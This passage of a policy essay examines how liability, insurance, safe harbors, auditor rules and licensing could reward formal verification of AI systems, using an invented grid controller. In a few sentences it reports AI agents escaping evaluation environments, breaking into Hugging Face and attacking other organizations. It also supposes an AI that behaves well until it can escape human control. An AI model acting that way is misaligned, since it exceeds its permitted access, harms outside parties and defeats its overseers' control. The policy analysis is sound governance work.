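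The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions, and a proof could help it do so. If a district lost power and residents blamed the controller, the manufacturer could show that the certified version was running and could not have issued a command that breached the voltage limits as long as the sensors were accurate. The court would then look at the sensors, or at whether the limits were right. Those limits do not bind the court, which judges the controller by the safety the public can legitimately expect, so a controller that met its specification by cutting off a hospital would probably still be defective.

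Manufacturers also have a state-of-the-art defense, which lets them escape liability by showing that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The directive lets member states remove this defense under certain conditions. Under the earlier directive, the EU's Court of Justice held in a 1997 case against the United Kingdom that the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, whatever the custom of the industry. This could become important for verification, because once published tools can find a class of faults in grid controllers, a supplier that never ran those tools will find it hard to argue that nobody could have discovered the fault.

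The operator may be exposed too, because electricity is also a product under the directive. In 2022 the same court decided a case about Enedis, a French network operator, after an overvoltage damaged a customer's equipment. It held that a distribution operator that changes the voltage of electricity for final customers counts as the producer of that electricity. The court was again applying the earlier directive, but its reasoning would probably carry over to the new one.

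The directive does not cover a large part of the harm from a blackout. People can claim compensation under it for death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but companies cannot claim for lost production. In the invented example, much of the $2 billion might be business losses, which the supplier would have to pay only if another law required it. The directive also does not require insurance.

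### How firms responded in other industries

The evidence from other industries is mixed. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared manufacturers' expected liability costs with their research spending and new product launches. At low and moderate costs, more liability went with more innovation, and it raised research intensity by 15 percent at the average firm. At very high costs, the effect was negative. The effect on research was stronger for new products than for production processes, which suggests that firms were redesigning what they sold. AI developers with unlimited liability for catastrophes could easily face costs high enough to reduce innovation.

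Liability risk can drive away suppliers and reduce innovation, as it did in medical implants. Vitek, an American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after many of its products failed, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied one of the materials. Suppliers of similar polymers saw how exposed they were, and some stopped selling to implant makers. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) uses a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected one. It finds that the jump in suppliers' liability risk caused a large fall in implant innovation but had no significant effect on polymer patenting.

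This worryingly resembles the open-weight rule. Supplying a general model for a grid controller may bring a frontier developer little revenue and a large potential liability, as supplying polymer for implants did for DuPont. Developers might then refuse to supply anyone who works on critical infrastructure, including firms that want to use the model to search for proofs. Holding suppliers liable only for models that make decisions in service, and not for development tools, would avoid some of this.

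Lawsuits can also delay new products without stopping research. Galasso and Luo (2026), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, studied leading medical-device firms and found that both defendants and other firms in the same device categories became less likely to introduce new products. The effect did not spread to other categories, and patenting did not slow. For AI, releasing new systems more slowly could do harm or good, depending on how dangerous those systems are.

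Fear of accidents can also encourage safer technology. In *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (2021), Galasso and Luo studied radiation scanners after the press reported in late 2009 that some patients had received excessive doses. Patents for risk-reducing technology and new products both increased for scanners relative to similar devices. The study measured the effect of public alarm rather than a change in liability law. It is still the closest of these cases to what supporters of verification hope for, since engineers knew how to reduce the dose and hospitals wanted machines that did.

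Making buyers liable may create the same demand. Some American states cap damages for pain and suffering, and a study summarized by the Cato Institute found that these caps reduced patenting in medical instruments by roughly 14 percent. The proposed explanation is that doctors who fear lawsuits buy safer equipment, which makes inventing it more profitable. If grid operators behave like doctors, the Future of Life Institute's first bill gives up this demand by exempting them, and the companion bill, which covers them, would probably help the makers of verified controllers more.

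Some firms respond to liability by keeping few assets that a judgment could take. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins compared industries that exposed workers to different levels of long-term danger. They estimated that attempts to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations by about 20 percent between 1967 and 1980. An AI company could do the same by putting its grid business in a subsidiary with few assets. The model bill partly prevents this by also holding liable anyone who controls a frontier developer through day-to-day authority over its models, but a passive parent company would still escape liability.

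### When insurers reduce risk

Compulsory insurance makes such subsidiaries less attractive, because even a company with few assets must buy a policy. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), Judson Boomhower studied a Texas rule of this kind for oil and gas producers. The rule improved the environmental record of small firms and reduced their output. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records.

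Owners of underground fuel tanks in the United States have to show that they can pay for leaks. Michigan at first covered cleanup costs through a state fund, then ended this coverage and left owners to buy private insurance. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White found that the change reduced the frequency of leaks by more than 20 percent. They attribute the drop to private insurers charging less for safer tanks, which the state fund had not done. A lower premium for a verified controller would give firms a similar incentive to choose one.

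Car insurance is a less encouraging example. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) found that when American states made it compulsory, fewer drivers went uninsured but traffic deaths rose. Drivers presumably took less care once someone else would pay. Economists call this moral hazard, and it affects every kind of insurance to some degree.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) tries to explain why the results differ. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness that cover encourages. The insurer can make the customer pay part of each loss, vary the premium with the risk, inspect the customer's operations and refuse claims after gross negligence. But insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win business or rewarded customers for completing checklists rather than reducing risk. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites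 AI risks, expects insurance to reduce harm most where accidents are catastrophic and hurt third parties. Buyers can punish the maker of a product that injures them, but people who lose power when a controller fails usually cannot punish its maker.

For frontier AI, Trout rejects a broad insurance requirement that developers could satisfy with shallow coverage. He favors a narrow requirement for catastrophic risks, preferably met through a single specialized insurer that the developers own together. He would bar developers from using an insurer they own alone, since no outside money would be at risk. A shared insurer would have reason to pay for tools that check proofs, because every member would benefit. But it might be slow to penalize its largest owners, and without a competitor, its customers could not switch insurers if it made mistakes.

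In 1894 fire insurers backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories. They paid when buildings burned down, so they needed honest assessments of electrical equipment. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) contrasts this with proposals that let AI developers choose and pay their own certifiers. An insurer that approves a bad system loses money, while a certifier paid by the developer may win repeat business. The argument seems right for accidents likely enough to affect the insurer's accounts, but it is weaker for accidents so rare that an insurer can underprice them for decades before anyone notices.

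It is unclear whether insurers would sell the necessary cover. They already insure some AI products against errors, and Munich Re has covered the performance of AI models since 2018. But CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that insurers are also withdrawing from AI risks. It wants Congress to prepare federal support for losses that the private market cannot absorb. If nobody sells the required policy, the requirement becomes a ban. That may be tolerable for a general agent on a power grid, but if insurers did not consider certificates, the ban would also keep the verified controller off the market.

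Investors could supply some of the money through catastrophe bonds, which pay a high return but lose value when a defined disaster happens. Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, suppose that five leading developers each pay about $10 million a year. If investors demanded a return of 10 to 14 percent a year, those payments would support $350 million to $500 million of cover. That is at most a quarter of the damage in the invented example, although they think the market could grow to several billion dollars within years.

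Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability could hurt the people it is meant to protect if it raised their cost of insuring against injury by more than the extra safety was worth. The risk is smaller for a law that covers only catastrophes, which ordinary policies would struggle to cover anyway.

### Catastrophes that no defendant could pay for

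A common objection is that liability comes too late, because damages cannot restore a society after an irrecoverable catastrophe and there may be no court left to award them. One partial reply is that liability is supposed to work before the accident, by making the firm expect to pay. But this fails for such catastrophes, because a firm that would be bankrupted by causing $2 billion of harm has no more to lose by causing $2 trillion.

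Weil's solution is to make firms pay for near misses. Suppose a faulty controller blacks out one town, and the same fault could have brought down the national grid. Under ordinary rules, the firm pays only for the town's losses. Weil would add punitive damages for the risk of the larger disaster, so that the firm pays for that risk while it still has money and the courts still work.

The size of catastrophe that these charges can cover depends on how common near misses are. If 1,000 near misses happen for each catastrophe, a court can charge a thousandth of the catastrophe's cost each time. If firms and their insurers can pay at most $2 billion per case, the charges can then cover a catastrophe of up to $2 trillion. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, the limit falls to $20 billion. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. With the same $2 billion limit,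 fully deterring an accident of that size would require about 8,000 near misses for each one.

Grid failures probably fit this scheme fairly well, since engineers can trace how a local fault might have spread. An AI system that behaves well until it has a chance to escape human control fits it badly, because it may give no warning. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepted that his approach would not work very well if developers expected near misses to be rare. He also worried that developers would work to prevent small accidents without making large ones less likely. His remedy is to base damages on how much the precautions against the small accident would also have reduced the larger risk. Formal verification would do well by this standard if one proof covered both the town and the national grid.

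American courts would have difficulty adopting this on their own. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and Weil knows of no precedent for calculating them from harm that did not happen. A legislature would probably have to change the law on both points. Courts would then need estimates of how close each accident had come to disaster, and experts on the two sides would dispute them.

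In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. The incident is an example of what a near miss might look like. Weil observes that a much worse incident would involve the same weakened safeguards and failed containment. To set punitive damages, however, a court would have to quantify the worse incident.

Another option, proposed in Oxford Law Blogs (2025), is to make frontier developers jointly liable for catastrophic damages beyond what the responsible firm can pay. American nuclear law similarly requires all reactor operators to contribute after a serious accident at any one of them. Suppose ten firms in the invented example each have $400 million. If one causes the $2 billion accident, the other nine owe about $178 million each. Verification is still worth only $18 million to the firm that decides whether to buy it, but it saves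 the other nine $72 million a year between them. They would have good reason to insist on it, and would save money even if they paid the $30 million themselves.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes compulsory government insurance for losses too large for the whole industry to cover. Developers would pay fees that rose with their risk, as estimated by surveys of experts. These fees would not depend on anyone suing after a catastrophe. To encourage verification, the government would have to charge less for verified systems, and it would need some basis for deciding how much less.

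Insurers can also prevent accidents more directly. If the law forbids developers to train or deploy a system without insurance, an insurer can stop a project before any harm occurs by refusing to cover it. Aguirre would also let judges halt activities that clearly endanger the public. Both measures act early enough, but they depend on someone judging the system in advance, as a licensing authority would, rather than on damages. Aguirre thinks liability is the wrong mechanism for preventing large-scale risks and wants regulation to do it instead. Weil favors liability more, but he too would consider requiring prior approval, as drug regulation does, if near misses turned out to be unlikely.

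## Should verification shield a firm from liability?

Some legislators want to reward verification with a safe harbor, a rule that reduces or removes liability for those who meet a stated standard. Under the weakest version, the court only hears evidence that the system was certified. A stronger version makes the court presume that the firm took reasonable care until the victims show otherwise. A legislature could also cap the damages a certified firm pays, or give it full immunity.

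### What each shield rewards

The invented firm from the previous section shows how these rules differ. Verification costs it $30 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $2 billion accident from 5 percent to 0.5 percent. Victims recover damages in 30 percent of cases, and this time the firm has enough money to pay in full. Suppose a certificate lowers that share to 25 percent if it counts only as evidence and to 10 percent if it creates a presumption. Suppose also that the liability cap is $400 million.

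The firm could buy a proof, or it could go to a lax certifier and buy an empty certificate that prevents no accidents. If it buys the proof, its engineers might later find that the specification missed a fault that adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of the accident.

| Legal effect of the certificate | Yearly value of the proof to the firm | Yearly value of the empty certificate | Yearly value of fixing the missed fault |
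|---|---|---|---|
| None | $27 million | $0 | $6 million |
| Admissible evidence | $27.5 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| Presumption of reasonable care | $29 million | $20 million | $2 million |
| Cap of $400 million | $29.4 million | $24 million | $1.2 million |
| Full immunity | $30 million | $30 million | $0 |

Full immunity adds only $3 million to the value of the proof, because the proof has already prevented most of the accidents, but it adds $30 million to the value of the empty certificate. With immunity, the two are worth the same to the firm, so it would buy the cheaper one. A strong shield therefore adds more value to bad certificates than to good ones, unless the law is strict about which certificates qualify.

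Suppose fixing the missed fault costs $3 million a year and prevents $20 million of expected harm. The firm would fix it if the certificate had no legal effect or counted only as evidence, but not under the three stronger rules. A presumption may work better than the table suggests, because victims could rebut it with the engineers' report of the fault. But managers might then prefer that the engineers not look for faults.

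If a proof is sound, a liability shield would also cover little except errors in the specification, the world model or the installation, which are the errors the firm should still be looking for. Quantitative bounds are a little different because they allow some accidents even when every assumption is right. A legislature could reasonably protect a firm from punitive damages for those accidents.

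A presumption of reasonable care helps a firm only when the court considers fault, so it would not help against a strict-liability claim under the Future of Life Institute's catastrophic-harm bill. It would also do little against a claim that a product was defective, because the court then judges the product rather than the maker's conduct. Aguirre's proposal avoids this problem by moving guaranteed safe systems from strict liability to fault-based liability. That is a much larger reward than a presumption, and developers would lobby hard over what counts as guaranteed safe.

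### How California's bill lost its shield

California's legislature has considered nearly the whole range of shields in a single bill. State Senator Jerry McNerney's Senate Bill 813 first proposed close to full immunity, in March 2025. The attorney general would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. Certification would have given developers, and the companies that used their products, a defense against claims for injury or property damage, except where the defendant had harmed someone intentionally.

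*SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a California Senate Judiciary Committee staff analysis, applies the liability shield to a hypothetical company that buys certified self-driving vehicles, notices serious safety problems and puts the vehicles on the road anyway. If one of them killed a pedestrian, the victim's family could recover nothing from the company or the developer. The analysis also warns that companies would avoid examining certified products so that nobody could show they had caused harm intentionally.

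Opponents objected for different reasons. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that courts could already take good safety standards into account, and that victims should not lose their rights because of a bad one. A coalition of advocacy groups objected to giving private bodies so much regulatory power. It also questioned whether anyone except perhaps the bill's sponsor, Fathom, could qualify as a certifier. Fathom did hope to become one. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" were vague and that the attorney general's office lacked the necessary technical expertise. TechNet, a trade association, preferred established bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization.

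A group of academics and civil society experts supported the bill because independent experts could revise standards faster than a traditional agency. This is a good argument for private standard-setting, but it does not explain why a certified firm should escape liability.

McNerney agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had exercised reasonable care. The change removed protection for companies that used the product, and it let victims overcome the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contradicted it. This presumption is weak, probably closer to the second row of the table than the third.

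Later amendments removed the presumption. By June 2026, the bill proposed a state commission to write AI safety standards. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists a further amendment, adding a sentence on how courts should treat an audit. The legislature then dropped the commission but kept the sentence about audits.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. Under the enacted text (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026), when someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, the exact meaning is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. If the Consumer Attorneys were right about what courts could already do, the provision changes little. An audit could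 even help the victims if its report described a deficiency that the company never fixed.

### Auditors, the registry and the governor's order

SB 813 creates a category of auditor called an independent verification organization. To be designated, an organization must show the state's Government Operations Agency its expertise in assessing AI risks and describe the benchmarks, metrics and methods it plans to use. Designated organizations report on their methods and funding each year, and the agency must set procedures for suspending them over conflicts of interest, poor records or cybersecurity lapses. Developers do not have to hire a verification organization, and failing to follow a standard does not by itself make a company liable.

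The law rewards audits rather than formal proofs. A "covered AI audit" covers the internal controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law. An earlier version would have covered whether the AI system itself met minimum safety requirements. A verification organization could run a proof checker, but the law gives no extra weight to the result. A supplier with a machine-checked proof but no audit does not benefit from the new sentence, though it can still offer the proof as ordinary evidence.

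It is also uncertain which standards count. The agency no longer has to write standards for AI systems, but it must "identify and consider" existing ones when it decides who qualifies as a verification organization. A court may have to decide whether this makes those standards "identified" under the law.

A companion law, Assembly Bill 1405, regulates the auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit in California without registering. According to Mondaq, auditors may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, had major responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit. They must describe any deficiencies, the remedies and the limits of the audit in their reports, and keep the reports for at least ten years.

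Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), issued on 18 September, requires the agency to publish its criteria for verification organizations by 1 May 2027, eight months before the deadline in SB 813. Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027 as the opening date of the auditor registry. The order supports the December date, since its May deadline applies only to the criteria.

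The order also asked for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on four possible changes to the law:

- placing verification organizations inside the laboratories of large frontier developers;
- having them verify the developers' safety frameworks and risk assessments;
- requiring a tested way to shut down a frontier model;
- adding loss-of-control incidents to those that developers must report.

Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that some of these ideas, including the shutdown mechanism, came from a bill Newsom vetoed two years earlier. He changed course after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and attacked other organizations.

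The agency met its deadline, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by Anadolu Agency. The governor's announcement two days later, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), described a much tougher system. The state would set baseline standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. These proposals are not binding until the legislature acts.

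At present, a developer that pays for an audit can present itself in court as more careful than its rivals. If audits become compulsory for every large developer, a court will learn little from the fact that one took place and will have to look at what the auditor found.

### What other American bills would reward

Ohio's House Bill 628 also proposes independent verification organizations. In its letter opposing SB 813, TechNet cited the Ohio bill as part of a growing patchwork of state rules that might conflict. This objection is stronger for technical standards than for legal effects. A developer would struggle to build a different model for each state, but it can use the same audit in several states even if some courts give it more weight than others. If Ohio offered a presumption of care, a national developer might get an audit there first and then use the same report as evidence in California.

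The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would reward disclosure instead of audits. It would protect AI developers from civil lawsuits over errors when a professional, such as a doctor or a lawyer, uses their product to serve a client. In return, developers would have to publish and update documents describing how the model works, how they evaluated it and where it tends to fail. The protection would not cover reckless or willful misconduct.

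The idea is that a professional who knows a tool's weaknesses can guard against them and should answer for the result. That is reasonable for a lawyer who can look up every case the model cites, but less convincing for an engineer who asks a general agent for a repair schedule and has no practical way to check how it reached its answer. An agent that operated the grid by itself would probably fall outside the bill, since no professional would stand between it and the public. In the table's terms, disclosure costs the developer little and may prevent few accidents, yet it would earn nearly the strongest shield.

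### Older shields that depend on government review

The SAFETY Act of 2002 is closer to a reward for verification. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress worried that companies would not sell anti-terrorism products if one failure could bankrupt them. The act lets the Department of Homeland Security "designate" a product, which limits the seller's liability to the amount of insurance the department requires it to carry. A seller can also apply for certification. The department then reviews the design and decides whether the product will perform as intended, conforms to the seller's specifications and is safe to use. Certification creates a presumption that blocks most claims unless the seller misled the department through fraud or willful misconduct.

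Tying the cap to insurance ensures at least some money for victims, which a cap alone does not. But the act protects companies whose products fail to stop a terrorist, who is the main wrongdoer. When a grid controller causes a blackout, there is no such third party to share the blame. The strongest argument for the shield is that someone else's crime should not ruin a company. That argument therefore applies much better to a verified firewall than to a verified controller.

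Courts have had little chance to interpret the act. In 2018 MGM Resorts asked them to rule that it owed nothing to victims of the previous year's mass shooting in Las Vegas, on the grounds that a security contractor's services at the event were certified under the act. MGM settled with the victims for up to $800 million before any court had decided how far the act's protection extended.

A 1976 federal law bars states from imposing medical device safety requirements that differ from federal ones or add to them, and manufacturers have argued that this blocks many lawsuits. Under Supreme Court rulings, whether the law blocks a suit depends on how closely the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examined the device.

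In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a patient sued over a failed pacemaker part. The FDA had cleared the part because it was substantially equivalent to one already on sale, a review that took about 20 hours on average. The Supreme Court let her claims proceed because the agency had reviewed the part's equivalence, not its safety. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a catheter burst in a patient's artery. The FDA had given the catheter full premarket approval, a review of safety and effectiveness that took 1,200 hours on average. The Court held that federal law blocked the patient's claims of negligence and strict liability, though patients can still sue when a manufacturer violates the federal requirements.

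This grading suits AI well. An audit of a company's paperwork resembles the 20-hour review and should not block lawsuits. If a public agency examined a proof along with its specification and world model, that review would be closer to premarket approval. Few products would qualify, as has been true of devices. In 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices by the lighter route and gave full approval to 32.

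Even full approval can miss dangers, particularly after updates. In 2004 the FDA approved Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis, a thin wire that connects a defibrillator to the heart, as a change to an approved product, without new clinical trials. Medtronic stopped selling it in 2007 because the wires could fracture. Federal courts followed *Riegel* and dismissed many patients' claims, although Medtronic later agreed to pay $268 million to settle. This is a strong reason to end any shield for an AI system as soon as the supplier changes the model, and to restore it only with a new certificate.

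### Auditors who depend on their clients

Most proposals let the company choose and pay its auditor. The California Senate Judiciary Committee expected certifiers to compete for clients by lowering their standards. SB 813 responds by banning fees that depend on the result, but it still lets the company under assessment pay the auditor market rates, so an auditor can lose the next contract by being strict.

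Even well-intentioned auditors face this pressure. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The November recommendations include letting the state revoke auditors' licences for insufficient independence and having officials consider assigning auditors to companies.

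An experiment in India suggests that assigning auditors to firms could help a lot. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes their work with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the regulator assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their emissions. Because the experiment changed several rules together, it cannot show how much assignment alone would help. An AI developer's risk assessment is also harder to check than a chimney reading.

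The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit and fund AI evaluators. It argues that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on evaluations done by the companies themselves or by outside evaluators they select.

Formal proof reduces the conflict of interest, because a checking program gives the same answer no matter who pays for it. But an expert who wants repeat business could still approve a poor world model or a specification that leaves out the hospital. The state should therefore take particular care over who reviews those two documents.

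### Standards that fall behind

A firm with a strong liability shield has little reason to do more than its certificate requires. This matters most in a field where the dangers and the methods of finding them change within months. The California Senate Judiciary Committee feared a "check-the-box" approach, in which firms would stop working on safety once they were certified.

American negligence law has long allowed courts to hold a firm liable even when it followed common industry practice. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather forecasts. Few tug owners provided radios at the time. The court still held the owners liable, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. If a certificate had given the owners immunity without requiring a radio, they would have escaped liability.

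California's "relevant to, but not conclusive of" wording leaves courts free to rule the same way. SB 813 also requires the agency to review its criteria regularly as technology changes. The Alliance for Secure AI, which supported the bill when it still included a commission, liked that the legislature would not write technical requirements into statute, where they could become obsolete before taking effect. The Chamber of Commerce replied that no seven commissioners could know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI.

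A stronger shield would need an expiry date. A SAFETY Act designation typically lasts five to eight years, which is far too long for a frontier model but might be acceptable for a small grid controller that never changes. A legislature could also end the protection for a particular danger once the supplier learns of it. The supplier in the example would then have a reason to fix the missed fault, but the law would have to separately require it to keep looking for others.

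### Paying victims without a lawsuit

Any liability shield that does more than let a firm use verification as evidence in court leaves some victims without compensation they would otherwise have received. One response is to compensate victims without requiring them to prove fault, as Congress did for childhood vaccines in 1986, after lawsuits had driven several manufacturers out of the market. People with certain injuries can claim from a federal program funded by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. The program has paid out more than $5 billion, while manufacturers have broad protection from lawsuits.

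A flat tax funds compensation but gives a manufacturer no reason to make a safer product. An AI fund would need to charge according to risk, as Trout's proposal for government insurance would. It would also need to charge uncertified firms. In the invented example, a certified firm would pay $30 million for verification and $10 million a year into a fund that compensated victims in full. An uncertified firm outside the fund would expect to pay only $30 million in damages, compared with the certified firm's total of $40 million, so no firm would join voluntarily. If the fund charged the uncertified firm $100 million, verification would cut that charge by $90 million a year, the same saving as under strict liability with full payment, and victims would not have to sue.

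The fund would take 200 years to collect the cost of one accident from a single certified firm, so it would have to pool many firms or borrow from the government. A fund with enough money may still pay few claims. The United States has a separate program for injuries from vaccines and drugs used in public health emergencies. Years later, it had paid only a small fraction of the more than 10,000 claims it received over COVID-19 products, while federal law barred nearly all lawsuits against the manufacturers. A legislature that takes away its citizens' right to sue should therefore set deadlines for the fund's decisions and let victims sue if the fund misses one.

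## How would licensing work for AI that controls critical infrastructure?

A licence would apply before an AI system is used, whereas safe harbors and compensation funds matter only after an accident. A grid operator, for example, could not connect an AI controller until a regulator had agreed that it was safe enough. Neither the European Union nor the United States issues such a licence for AI today, but regulators of aircraft, railways and nuclear plants have approved control software for decades. An AI regulator could copy most of their procedure.

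### The grid controller's application

The application would begin with a hazard analysis, which lists the ways the controller could hurt people. High voltage can start fires in homes, low voltage can stall the pumps that supply water, and a badly timed command can set off failures across the network. For each hazard, the engineers judge how bad the result would be and work backward to possible causes, such as a wrong command, a correct command that arrives late, or a sensor stuck at one reading. At this stage, they should also notice that the controller could keep the voltage within safe limits by cutting off power to a suburb.

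The regulator then sets a tolerable failure rate. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats the risk of an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is estimated to happen more than once in 5,000 years. Suppose the grid regulator adopts this limit for a blackout of similar severity and allots the controller a tenth of it, leaving the rest for storms, worn equipment and attackers. The controller may then cause such a blackout at most once in 50,000 years. If a backup takes over safely in 99 out of 100 failures, the main controller may fail dangerously at most once in 500 years.

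The regulator should check the backup's reliability figure most closely. If both controllers read the same voltage sensor, and one dangerous failure in 20 starts with that sensor, the backup can protect the grid in at most 95 of 100 dangerous failures. The main controller then has to be five times as reliable, with one dangerous failure in 2,500 years. No test of practical length can show this, so the applicant needs a proof or a quantitative bound.

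The specification turns the hazards into limits that a verifier can use. Besides the voltage limits and the cap on disconnections, it would include a list of hospitals the controller may never disconnect and a deadline for each command. The applicant submits the certificate as evidence, along with tests of the proof's assumptions, such as sensor accuracy and switch speed. Independent reviewers can rerun the proof checker with little effort. They should spend most of their time on the hazard list and the world model, because the checker cannot help them there.

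If the regulator approves, the licence sets operating limits: the network, the software version, the range of demand and the number of sensors that must be working. Outside those limits, the backup takes over. The operator also reports every mismatch that the monitor finds between the grid and the world model. If the application predicted two mismatches a year and the operator sees ten in a month, the world model is probably wrong, and the regulator should act even if nobody has lost power.

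Retraining the AI would require a new certificate, and so would some changes to the grid. For example, a large new data center can invalidate the world model even if the code stays the same. The regulator could require only notice for trivial changes, such as a new screen layout.

Revoking a licence is harder here than in aviation, because an airline can park an aircraft but a grid operator has to keep the power on. The licence should therefore require the operator to show in advance that it can run the grid on the backup or by hand, and to practise doing so. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the American cybersecurity agency wrote with eight partner agencies, warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to manage without it. Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitors and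 controls physical equipment.

### Who should hold the licence

The licence for an AI system that controls a power grid could go to the developer, which trained the system and knows its weaknesses, the integrator, which connected it to the sensors and switches, or the operator, which runs the grid and decides when to override the system. Aviation regulators avoid a similar choice by issuing several certificates. The manufacturer holds one for the design, each aircraft has its own, and the airline needs another to carry passengers.

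A similar split would suit the grid. The developer could get one design approval and use it with fifty operators, each of which would need an operating licence for its own network. The integrator would sign a statement that the installation matches the assumptions in the proof. If the law allows only one licence, the operator should hold it, as nuclear plant operators do, because the operator sees every change to the grid and can switch to the backup.

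An operator without access to an AI model needs contracts that give it evidence about the model. CISA advises operators to agree on responsibilities with the AI manufacturer, the equipment supplier and the integrator. It also wants vendors to tell customers when they find signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Licensing rules could make both of these conditions of approval.

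### What aircraft certifiers require

Aircraft software is the closest working model. The manufacturer first works out what would happen if a function failed. The answer determines how much work the software needs under DO-178C, a standard that the American aviation body RTCA published in 2011.

| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Tolerated failure rate for the function, per flight hour | DO-178C objectives |
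|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually the loss of the aircraft | One in a billion | 71 |
| B | Hazardous, with serious injuries or a few deaths | One in 10 million | 69 |
| C | Major, with a much heavier workload for the crew or some injuries | One in 100,000 | 62 |
| D | Minor | One in 1,000 | 26 |
| E | None | No limit | 0 |

The failure rates apply to aircraft systems, not to software faults. A Level A program is one whose developer met 71 objectives for planning, reviewing, testing and record-keeping. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) recommend this kind of documentation and outside validation as a model for AI, so that authorities can audit the software at every stage of its life.

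The tests become much stricter at the higher levels. Suppose a program opens a circuit breaker if the voltage is too high and no engineer has overridden the program. Level C requires tests that run every statement in the program. Level A also requires a pair of tests showing that changing only the voltage can change whether the breaker opens, and another pair showing the same for the override.

A supplement called DO-333 lets developers replace some reviews and tests with formal proof. The method must be sound, which means it never reports that a property holds when it might not. Developers must justify every assumption. If the proof covers the source code, they must also show that the compiled program behaves the same way. Some tests on the real hardware are still compulsory. In *Testing or Formal Verification* (2013), Yannick Moy and colleagues describe how Airbus replaced some tests of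 individual software units with proofs.

Line 14 of the Paris Métro, which opened in 1998 with driverless trains, uses software developed with the B method. A developer using this method starts from an abstract specification and proves that each more detailed version still satisfies it, until the last version can be translated into code. Thierry Lecomte and colleagues report in *Formal Methods in Safety-Critical Railway Systems* (2007) that the team wrote over 110,000 lines of B, which produced 86,000 lines of Ada code. They also report that nobody had found a bug in that code after the proofs were finished, in testing or in nine years of operation. Lecomte's company sells tools for the B method, so it has an interest in the result, but faults on a busy metro line would be hard to hide. However, trains on a closed track are much easier to model than a national grid.

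Neural networks fit this system badly. DO-178C calls for developers to trace each piece of code to a requirement, and nobody can do that for one weight among millions. But a small filter that checks the network's commands is ordinary software and could go through the process today. ASTM F3269, a standard for drones, similarly lets a complex function fly the aircraft while a simpler, trusted monitor can hand control to a backup.

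### What the 737 MAX certification missed

The Boeing 737 MAX passed certification with software that met its requirements. A function called MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On flights in October 2018 and March 2019, the sensor gave false readings and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

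Boeing's hazard assessment rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic. It assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and correct it within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the simulator tests behind this assumption did not reproduce the other alarms that a failed sensor sets off. According to a 2020 House of Representatives committee report, a Boeing test pilot once took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and found the result catastrophic. A catastrophic rating would have changed the design, because US rules do not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe.

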